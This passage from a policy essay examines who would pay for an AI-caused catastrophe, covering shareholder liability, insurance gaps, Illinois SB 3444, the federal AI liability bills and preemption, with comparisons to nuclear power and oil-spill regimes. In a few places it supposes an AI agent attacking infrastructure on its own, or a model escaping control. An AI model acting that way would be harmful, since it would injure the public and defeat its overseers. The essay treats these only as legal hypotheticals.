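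A developer could in principle limit its liability to $1 billion, the cap in the table, without any legislation by releasing its most dangerous model through a subsidiary with $1 billion in assets. This would be hard in practice because the parent would still be liable for its own carelessness, and it would probably have trained the model and written the safeguards. Courts can also ignore the separation between the companies ("piercing the corporate veil"), but they do this only in exceptional cases.

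Hansmann and Kraakman propose to end limited liability for torts. Shareholders would pay the unpaid damages in proportion to the shares they held. In their example, a hotel fire causes $200 million more damage than the hotel company can pay, and an investor who owns 5% of the company owes $10 million. The proposal would keep limited liability for debts such as loans, because lenders can negotiate their own protection.

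Shareholders would try to sell their shares before they became liable. To prevent this, the proposal makes liable whoever holds the shares when victims file their claims, or when managers learn that claims are very likely, if that happens first. If the company dissolves without a successor, its last shareholders are liable.

Suppose the law did make the developer liable for the whole trillion, and that its shares had been worth $1.1 trillion before the attack. The shareholders would owe the missing $870 billion, or about 79 cents for each dollar their shares had been worth. Someone with $10,000 of shares would lose the shares and owe another $7,900. Before buying shares, investors would want to know how the developer was protecting power grids.

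The main objection is that courts could not collect the money. A listed company may have millions of shareholders, and the legal scholar David Leebron, whom Hansmann and Kraakman quote, thought that pursuing each of them would almost never be worth the cost. Critics also say that courts in one state or country may have no power over shareholders in another. Investors beyond the courts' reach would then be the natural buyers of a dangerous company's shares, since they could take the profits without the risk of liability.

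Hansmann and Kraakman reply that wealthy people and institutions own most shares, that a bankruptcy court already collects debts from thousands of people, and that collecting from most shareholders would be enough to change how companies behave. They admit that disputes over jurisdiction could be among the most troublesome problems. Their reply is fairly convincing for domestic shareholders, particularly ones as large as Google and Amazon, which both own shares in Anthropic, but much less so for investors abroad.

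Another difficulty is that, at Anthropic, most of the bill under the proposal would go to shareholders who could not have outvoted the founders. The founders jointly control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to Zvi, and the shares held by Google and Amazon carry no votes. Investors could still pay less for the shares or refuse to buy them, which would put some pressure on the company.

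Companies fail to cover the harm they cause more often than bankruptcies suggest. If a company with $3 billion causes $10 billion of harm, the victims may sensibly settle for $2.5 billion, and the company survives. This weakens the objection that the problem is too rare to justify such a large change in shareholder liability, which rests on how few listed companies have gone bankrupt over injuries. The change also has a precedent, since California made shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings until 1931.

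### How much insurance is there?

Insurance could in theory pay what the developer cannot, but Shavell explains why a company with too few assets has little reason to buy it. A policy that covered the full $1 trillion against a 1% annual risk would cost at least $10 billion a year. Only $1.3 billion of that would protect a developer with $130 billion from its own expected losses. The other $8.7 billion would cover harm to victims that the developer could not have paid for anyway. A company that cared only about its average financial result would therefore buy no insurance, so any shortage of cover is partly the developers' own choice.

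Little has been published about developers' insurance policies. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than 0.6% of the $52 billion that American victims of the grid attack might claim. OpenAI had also discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that it would own, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*. OpenAI said that it had insurance but no captive, and was looking at other arrangements. A captive can set money aside for victims, but the money comes from the developer.

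Anthropic's insurance has already fallen short on a claim unrelated to a catastrophe. Semafor reported in 2025 that the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had allegedly pirated, and would pay part of this from its own funds. Its insurers did not cover the full amount, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. He adds that Anthropic has promised some parties unlimited indemnities, so its liability under some contracts could exceed its usual caps.

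National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for any one insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover, and that insurers may also lack the expertise to cover it. Anthropic also calls the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving" and says it might be unable to get some kinds of cover at a reasonable price, or at all. Insurers are giving similar signals.

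The lack of expertise will be hard to fix while developers limit their most capable models to a small group of users, as Anthropic did with Mythos because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Pocock, writing for the broker Gallagher, asks how reinsurers, which insure insurers, can judge a model's risk when the evaluators they rely on have no access to it. Restricting access to make misuse less likely can therefore make the remaining risk harder to insure.

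Insurers have been removing AI cover from ordinary business policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites an April report in The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI damages. Neither figure measures how many companies have lost cover, because an insurer can file an exclusion and then use it sparingly.

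Businesses that use AI hold most of these policies, and frontier developers hold few if any. The policies still matter to the grid victims, who might sue the electricity company and the maker of the control software as well as the developer. If those two companies' policies excluded harm from AI, the victims could sue all three defendants and still find very little insurance to cover their losses.

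Many older policies don't mention AI and may cover it by accident, which insurers call silent coverage. Most of the exposure is now in this coverage, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers, academics and some employees of AI companies. Insurers have charged nothing for this risk and may not know how much of it they carry. Insurance works best when customers' losses are unrelated, but three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of the uses of AI that the report counts. A flaw in a popular model could therefore hurt thousands of customers on the same day and leave insurers with many claims at once.

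Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer policies worth billions of dollars by 2030, but only if they share data on incidents, agree on standards and learn to model AI catastrophes. Several contributors, including the lead author, who works for a company that insures AI, would profit from such a market, so the forecast may be optimistic. Even a $5 billion policy would pay less than a tenth of the $52 billion in the grid example. Trout and colleagues expect ordinary insurance to be too small for attacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons and loss of control, and suggest purpose-built arrangements such as a fund shared by developers or a government backstop.

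The report also warns that insurers could make a disaster worse by withdrawing cover afterwards. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, terrorism insurance collapsed, which stopped construction projects and grounded aircraft. The report suggests that, in the worst case, an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output. Most people who bore those losses would have no claim against anyone.

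### When nobody is left to sue

Damages can deter a company only if someone survives to bring a claim, a court can hear it, and the company still has assets worth taking. A large enough disaster would eliminate all three. Zvi notes that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. A developer's expected payment for causing human extinction is therefore zero, and doubling its assets, abolishing every liability cap or making its shareholders liable would not change that.

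A disaster well short of extinction could still have some of this effect. If a pandemic killed a third of the population, courts might close for years, insurers might fail, and money might lose most of its value. The developer would then expect to pay less for a catastrophe of that size than for a much smaller one.

The people who run the company would probably die in the worst cases too, so they have a strong reason to prevent them. But this only leads them to count their own lives and those of people they care about. An executive who would accept a small risk of dying in exchange for great wealth, or for a chance to cure diseases, would be accepting the same risk for eight billion other people. The threat of damages can make a company give some weight to strangers' losses when the harm is smaller, but not when it is extinction. Any legal pressure to prevent extinction therefore has to come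 earlier, through safety rules or through liability for smaller accidents, perhaps with punitive damages that reflect how much worse those accidents could have been.

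## Which bills would limit developers' liability, and which would extend it?

In February 2026 Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator in Illinois, introduced SB 3444, which would stop the victims of some AI disasters from suing the developer for carelessness. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Several members of Congress have instead proposed new rights to sue developers. By December 2026 the Illinois bill had stalled and Congress had not created any of the new rights.

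### What Illinois SB 3444 would protect

The text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or at a computing cost above $100 million. It protects the developer only from liability for a "critical harm". Such a harm must reach the size already described (100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage), and it must come about in one of two ways:

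- someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
- the model acts "with no meaningful human intervention" and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it until the model's release, and published a report on its test results at that time. It can redact trade secrets from the protocol and the report, and it can skip both if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated.

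The grid attack is large enough to count, but the criminal used no such weapon. He also chose the target and directed the attack, which is surely meaningful human intervention. The shield would probably not apply, and the widow could still sue for negligence. If an agent had attacked the grid without instructions, the developer could claim the shield. The developer might therefore owe billions when a criminal uses its product to start a disaster, but nothing when the product starts one on its own.

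SB 3444 would give developers an odd incentive in cases in between. Suppose the criminal typed one sentence and the agent then worked alone for three days. The developer would ordinarily argue that the criminal's choice caused the deaths, but under the bill it would do better to argue that he hardly took part.

The shield clearly covers the chemical weapon attack in the earlier example, where the company had quietly weakened its classifiers. The bill requires a developer to follow its protocol "prior to the release" of the model, but not afterwards. A company that weakened its safeguards a month after release could therefore still qualify, unless a court found that it had been reckless.

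The threshold also has a perverse effect. With damages of $10 million per death, a careless developer could owe $990 million if its model helped someone kill 99 people with nerve gas and injure nobody else, but would owe nothing if one more person died.

### The fight over the bill

OpenAI argued mainly for consistency. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team testified for the bill and warned against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to PPC Land (2026). She thought state laws could work if they moved towards a common federal system. A company spokesperson added that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses keep using the technology.

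Consistency is a good reason for states to ask for the same tests and reports, but a weaker reason to stop victims from suing. A liability shield in one state would also make state laws less consistent. A careful developer doesn't need much protection, since taking reasonable care is already a defence to negligence, though the shield would spare it some legal costs and the risk of a mistaken jury. Developers that were careless but not reckless would benefit most.

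Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic told Munis that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The company said it wanted to work with Cunningham on changes. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*, Anthropic instead testified for SB 3261, which would have required developers to get independent audits of their safety and child protection plans and report serious incidents to the attorney general. Munis reports that SB 3261 would also have made developers liable for some harms to children, including self-harm. The bill would have given the grid victims better evidence, but apparently no new claim.

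Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of the people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question, as he described it, mentioned no conditions, so the poll is a poor guide to what people would think of a conditional exemption. Cunningham himself wrote in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief.

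The bill never reached a vote. The Senate extended the bill's deadline four times, then returned it to the Assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). It will lapse when the legislature's term ends in January 2027 unless someone revives it first.

Illinois passed a different law, SB 315, which requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to undergo a yearly third-party audit. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* calls this the first requirement of its kind. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start in 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The law gives victims no right to sue under it, but it leaves their existing claims intact. If a developer had ignored an auditor's warning, that warning would be valuable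 evidence for the widow.

### What a safe harbour buys

SB 3444 is a safe harbour, which protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes this kind of immunity as a "carrot" that legislators can offer in return for audits and disclosure. In principle, a company protected from lawsuits can be more open about what it knows, because its published warnings and promises could otherwise be used as evidence against it.

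Whether the public gains depends on the conditions. Suppose the developer in the grid example faces a 1% chance of the attack and $52 billion in claims if it happens. Its expected liability is $520 million, and if it cares only about its average financial result, it will accept any conditions that cost less than that. If the only condition is that it publish some documents, which costs $5 million, it gains $515 million on average and the grid is no safer.

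If immunity instead required the $2 billion precaution from the earlier example, which halves the risk and saves society $5 billion on average, the developer would turn the offer down, because immunity is worth only $520 million to it. A developer has a financial reason to accept a voluntary safe harbour only if meeting its conditions costs less than the liability it removes. That liability is limited because American tort law leaves most of the trillion-dollar loss uncompensated. Legislators who wanted the precaution would have to require it or increase liability first.

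The conditions for SB 3444's liability shield are very easy to meet. The bill requires a "high-level summary" of a developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, but sets no minimum standard for any of them. Large developers already have to publish a framework under California's SB 53, and the bill treats compliance with another state's substantially similar framework as compliance with its own, so only developers too small for SB 53 would have had to do much to qualify. A developer with a similar protocol can also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety code for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed in 2025.

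Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would create a safe harbour for developers when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses an AI product to serve a client and the product makes an error. The developer would have to publish a description of the model and the instructions that govern its behaviour, and would lose the protection if it had been reckless. The rationale is that a trained professional can check the model's work and remains answerable to the client. The bill would not protect the developer in the grid example, because the criminal was not serving a client.

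In its early form, in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers that met the bodies' safety standards. Certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury and property damage. This would have been more demanding than the RISE Act, because developers would have had to satisfy someone outside the company. But it would also have given certifiers great power over victims' claims, and certifiers who compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient.

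The widow's chances depend heavily on the form of such a defence. If certification is a complete defence, she loses once the developer produces its certificate. If it only creates a presumption of reasonable care, she can still win by proving specific failures. If a statute sets up certification but gives certified developers no legal protection, the certificate is ordinary evidence, which a jury can weigh against the rest.

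### Bills that would extend liability

California came close to imposing a legal duty of care on frontier developers in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required them to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued for penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost, and more for later violations. Victims would still have had to sue under ordinary tort law.

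Anthropic asked for the bill to rely less on enforcement before any harm and more on liability after a catastrophe, and for the quality of a company's safety plan to count in deciding whether it had been careful. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered only the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Wiener's next attempt was SB 53, which requires transparency and leaves out the duty of care.

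The main proposals since then go further, because most would give the victims themselves a claim.

| Proposal | Who could sue | What they would have to show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general | A defective design, a missing warning, a broken express promise, or an unreasonably dangerous or defective product | In the Senate since September 2025; not passed |
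| AI Agent Accountability Act | State attorneys general and the US attorney general, for orders to stop; developers would also face civil and criminal liability | The developer knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | Announced on 1 October 2026; not passed |
| CLAIM Act | People harmed by an AI system, including third parties | The system caused harm by doing something that would be unlawful if a person did it | Discussion draft from October 2026 |
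| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Victims of a catastrophe | The developer's model caused catastrophic harm | Published in July 2026 for state legislators to use |

**The AI LEAD Act**, from Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would make AI systems products, settling a question that state courts have left open. In FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*, Hawley compares AI to a toy car that breaks and hurts a child, whose parents can sue the maker. To show that the model's design was defective, the widow would still have to prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. A rival's stronger safeguards would be good evidence of feasibility.

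The bill would also make unenforceable any contract term that unreasonably restricts a developer's liability. That might free the electricity company from the $500,000 limit in its contract, though a court would have to decide whether a limit agreed between two large businesses was unreasonable. The bill would apply even to harm that happened before it passed, if the suit was filed afterwards. Developers would surely challenge this as unfair.

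Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included similar rules in a much longer draft in March 2026. The harms it covers include financial harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). If courts read this broadly, few other changes in these bills would matter as much, because the factory owner who lost a week's orders might have a claim, and a developer's exposure in the grid example could rise from $52 billion towards the full $1 trillion.

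**The AI Agent Accountability Act**, which Hawley wrote with the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, would extend the federal law against hacking to the companies behind AI agents. According to MeriTalk, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, and a developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that it had reason to know could hack. Murphy says executives could go to prison.

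The developer's own safety tests would usually prove that it knew what the agent could do, so the main dispute at trial would be whether the safeguards were reasonable. That standard is close to negligence, except that the developer could also be prosecuted. The existing hacking law lets people sue for some losses, but it defines damage in terms of computers and data, so if the bill used the same definitions, the electricity company would have a better claim than the widow.

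Senators are trying to put more responsibility on developers, but at least one developer is trying to shift it to customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that a major provider's new commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term would affect liability only between the provider and its customers.

**The CLAIM Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the boldest federal proposal. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that it would make developers liable when their systems harm people through conduct that would be unlawful for a person, and would leave state law in place. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue. If these descriptions are right, courts would look first at what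 the model did, and how careful the developer was would matter much less.

Illinois's SB 3444 uses almost the same test as the CLAIM Act, but to limit liability. If an agent blacked out a region on its own, the fact that a person would have committed a crime by doing so would make the developer liable under the CLAIM Act, but would help protect the developer from liability under SB 3444. The widow's case is harder because the model only helped. A person who knowingly helps with an attack breaks the law, but a court would have to decide what it means for a model to know what its user is planning.

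**The Future of Life Institute's model bill** would avoid that problem. The institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Its *strict liability model bill one pager* (2026) proposes strict liability for all catastrophic harm that a frontier developer's model causes. The widow would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. If one company had built its model on another's, she could collect the full award from either, and the two could then divide the cost. A developer that released its model's weights would stay liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by other people's modified versions.

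This is the only one of the four proposals that focuses on extreme harms. It also addresses the worry that courts could not decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous, because liability would depend on the harm rather than the capability. But developers would still be unable to pay for the largest disasters, and the proposal could be hard on companies that release open models, because they cannot recall a model once a danger becomes clear. Legislators in New York and Rhode Island, working with Weil, have introduced bills that would increase developers' liability.

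### How preemption can limit liability

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Because the widow's negligence claim rests on state law, Congress could take it away in a bill about testing and reporting that barely mentioned victims. Carson (2025) argues in *A New Section 230* that preempting state AI laws would effectively give technology companies broad immunity, as Section 230 did for websites. He is right about the broadest forms of preemption, but the effect of a particular bill depends on which kinds of state law it displaces.

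A federal law that replaced only state AI statutes, such as SB 53, would leave the widow her claim, though she could no longer point to a breach of the state's rules. A law that also replaced judge-made claims would leave her no claim unless it created a federal one. A few words in the law can determine whether such claims survive. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked injury claims over a high-risk device that regulators had approved. In March 2026, the White House proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". The effect of that wording on injury claims would depend largely on whether a damages award counts as regulation.

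In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would stop states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years (eWeek, *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*). The draft would preserve common-law remedies, including product liability claims, according to a guide from Trahan's office (2026). In July the two introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would displace state frontier laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk. A victim could use the evaluators' findings in court if she could obtain them.

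### Anthropic's framework and its leaked draft

Anthropic took the clearest position of any developer in its June 2026 framework. It said Congress should displace state law only by enacting a regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, it said, people should keep their claims under state statutes and common law, and complying with the federal rules should not "itself confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability". That position rules out SB 3444's bargain, and apparently even a certificate that shifts the burden of proof.

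On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It would make developers test their models, report incidents and submit to outside evaluation, and it would override state laws on those subjects. The government could block a model only if there was an imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Only the Commerce Department could request a block, and a federal judge would have to approve it (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

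Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because the evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad" in a post quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered, though still weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

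For liability, the most important complaint came from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who pointed out that the draft appeared to stop states and their courts from suspending a model to prevent a catastrophe. Florida and the eight states that sued in October are already seeking orders of this kind against OpenAI. Under the draft, a court might be able to award damages after a disaster but not order a developer to stop before one, which is a poor arrangement for the largest disasters because damages deter those least.

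Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft preserved "the role of state common law on liability", that its risk threshold came from California law, and that meeting that threshold did not absolve companies of liability (statement quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also promised to rewrite the preemption section, which he conceded was "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). He compared the company's approach to federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices.

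Of those two examples, the medical device law blocked patients' claims in *Riegel*. But in nuclear power, the Supreme Court held in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) that a plutonium plant could owe punitive damages under state law even though only the federal government could regulate its safety. If Anthropic means what it wrote in June, it wants the nuclear rule, and its revised draft should say so unambiguously.

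Anthropic appears to have kept to its June position on immunity, but it looks less consistent on preemption. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that the draft was weaker than the framework and in places weaker than existing state laws, so by Anthropic's own test it should not have displaced any of those laws. Cimino replied that members of Congress had asked to see the ideas as a bill and that some would reject any bill that did not restrain regulation. His reply explains the compromise, but Anthropic had written the June condition to rule out that kind of compromise.

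### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. They are planning many AI bills, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), and the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described the same ambition in early December. Federal bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so Durbin and Hawley's bill, for instance, would have to be reintroduced.

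The change of control makes it much less likely that Congress will displace state AI laws, because Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. It does less to help bills that would create new rights to sue, because President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation and can veto a bill, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. According to National Law Review, bipartisan measures have the best chance, which favours Hawley's two bills over the CLAIM Act. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, has also drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risk with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. That bill could affect liability if it defined how much care a developer must take.

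Congress will most likely pass neither a broad liability shield nor a strict liability law in the next two years. The grid victims would then depend on existing state tort law and whatever state legislatures add to it.

### Where each developer stands

OpenAI and Anthropic have said the most about liability. For the other three companies, the best evidence is older and partly comes from individuals.

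| Developer | Stated position on liability |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supported SB 3444's shield in 2026 and wants a consistent national framework. Altman has separately suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks without human help. |
| Anthropic | Opposed SB 3444. Says that complying with federal rules should bring no immunity and that state liability claims should survive. |
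| Google DeepMind | Google told the White House in March 2025 that developers often cannot see or control how others use their models, and should not be responsible for misuse in those cases. |
| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, argued that making developers liable for bad uses of products built on their technology would stop its development. |
| xAI | No detailed company position. Musk said in 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047. |

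## Have other industries accepted responsibility while their liability was limited?

Anthony Cimino of Anthropic compared the company's draft bill to federal law on nuclear safety. Nuclear power is the best-known industry that is responsible for its disasters while Congress limits what it pays, and American reactor owners have had that limit since 1957. Oil companies have a liability limit for spills, which BP waived after the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010. In 1986 Congress passed a law that protects the makers of childhood vaccines from most lawsuits. The victims of the Bhopal disaster fared worst, even though Union Carbide, the American chemical company whose Indian subsidiary ran the plant, had no statutory limit.

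| Case | What the companies accepted | What limited their liability | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | All liability to the public for reactor accidents, up to the ceiling | A ceiling of about $16.3 billion per accident | Insurers, then all reactor owners if needed |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | The clean-up and all "legitimate" claims | A $75 million cap on most damages, which BP waived | Mostly BP |
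| Bhopal, 1984 | Moral responsibility | A dispute over which courts could hear the case, then a settlement | Union Carbide, its subsidiary and insurers |
| US childhood vaccines | Very little | Strict limits on suits against makers | A tax on each dose |

### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, private insurers could offer only $60 million of cover for a reactor accident. Power companies and equipment suppliers told Congress they would probably stay out of the industry unless their liability was limited, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set the limit at $560 million, of which the government would pay $500 million. From 1975, Congress gradually replaced the government's share with money from reactor owners. By 1982 there were enough large reactors for the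 owners to cover the whole amount.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how payment would work today:

1. The owner's insurance pays the first $500 million. Every reactor site must carry this cover.
2. If the harm is greater, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident. Together they come to $15 billion.
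3. A 5% surcharge on the retrospective premiums can raise the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. Above that, the owners owe nothing. Congress would decide whether to pay victims more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

If an accident caused $52 billion of compensable harm, as the grid attack might, this system would pay 31% of it. Collecting the owners' full contributions could take almost seven years, because no owner has to contribute more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. The annual limit exists because an owner might otherwise go bankrupt over someone else's accident. Arceneaux and colleagues found that smaller companies, and those with several reactors, might struggle to pay more than $50 million per reactor in a year.

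The Act also channels liability to the reactor's owner. If a faulty valve caused the accident, the owner's cover would pay for the valve maker's liability too. Brown (2021), in a submission for a group of energy contractors, argues that this makes claims simpler to process and settle. Victims do not have to work out which supplier was at fault, and the suppliers have much less to fear from a lawsuit.

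In the most serious accidents, the owner must also waive most of its legal defences. Claimants then have to prove only their injury or property damage, how much they lost, and that the radioactive release caused it, not that anyone was careless. But the waiver applies only if the commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and it has never declared one.

Without that declaration, the result can depend on where the accident happened. In three federal appeals circuits, a company that followed federal safety rules has a defence to liability. The Eighth Circuit instead let two sisters exposed to radiation at a Missouri site rely on state standards of care. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court declined to settle the disagreement in May 2026. Congress could leave AI developers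 and their victims with the same uncertainty if it passed safety rules without saying whether compliance is a defence.

The largest test of the system so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. The commission decided that it was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, but insurers still had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They later settled a class action over economic losses. When the last litigation ended in 2003, the insurers had spent about $71 million, $42 million of it on compensation and $29 million on expenses.

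That was a good result for the victims, but the accident did little harm to the public and had no detectable health effects. The insurers' first layer of cover was enough, so nobody has yet had to collect retrospective premiums. Reactor owners' own studies put the off-site economic cost of the worst accidents they considered at between $6 billion and $57 billion, depending on the plant. Damages to the public from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan passed $90 billion, and the Japanese government had to step in.

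### Is the nuclear limit a subsidy?

The limit on liability subsidizes reactor owners because it saves them the premium for insuring against harm above the limit. Benjamin Zycher argued in 1992 that this would be an actual subsidy only if an accident cost more than the limit, which had never happened. Anthony Heyes, an economist writing in Regulation (2002), replies that if the government paid his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, told a Senate subcommittee that there is no subsidy because the price of electricity includes the cost of the cover. Heyes answers that the cover leaves out harm above the limit. He is right on both points, but it is harder to establish how much the saving is worth.

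Estimates vary widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell extrapolated from the premiums that reactor owners already paid and estimated up to $33 million per reactor per year. Heyes and a co-author corrected an error in Dubin and Rothwell's reading of the insurance arrangements, which cut the figure by a factor of about ten. Heyes then rejected both estimates because the method assumes that someone at an insurance company knows the true risk and sets the premium accordingly, which he says is not the case.

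The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) instead combined engineering estimates of how often severe accidents would happen with estimates of the damage, and put the subsidy at only about $600,000 per reactor per year. Even if the subsidy were ten times larger, it would be only about 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. The office warned that its figure was not precise, and its published numbers are not quite consistent. It expected an accident costing $500 billion three times in every 100 million years, which works out at $15,000 a year, not $600,000.

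For 95 reactors, these estimates imply a total subsidy of between about $57 million and $3.1 billion a year, ignoring inflation. The industry's willingness to lobby for the limit suggests that companies value it highly, but that could reflect investors' fear of ruin as much as the expected cost of accidents.

The effect on safety is even less certain. Heyes argues that owners protected from the largest losses have less reason to prevent them, but concedes there is little hard evidence. Owners still have a lot to lose, since cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, almost fourteen times what the insurers spent on claims and litigation.

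Trout emphasises the pressure that insurers and other owners can apply. Nuclear insurers send specialist engineers to inspect plants and share their recommendations with the owners. After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs. All owners have a reason to support this policing, because any of them may have to pay for another's accident. But federal regulators also tightened their rules over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in safety came from the insurance system.

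### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico. Oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days. BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, said early on that the accident was not BP's but that BP was responsible for dealing with the oil. BP promised to pay all legitimate claims. Transocean, which owned the rig, instead asked a court to limit its liability to about $27 million under a shipping law from 1851.

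BP could have tried something similar. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 capped its liability for most economic and environmental damage at $75 million. In return, the Act made BP pay without proof of carelessness and let people claim for lost profits even if their own property was undamaged. A hotel that lost guests because of oil on a public beach could claim, which the factory owner in the grid example usually could not. But if the cap had held, such claimants would have had to share $75 million, plus whatever they could get from a federal trust fund that could pay up to $1 billion per spill.

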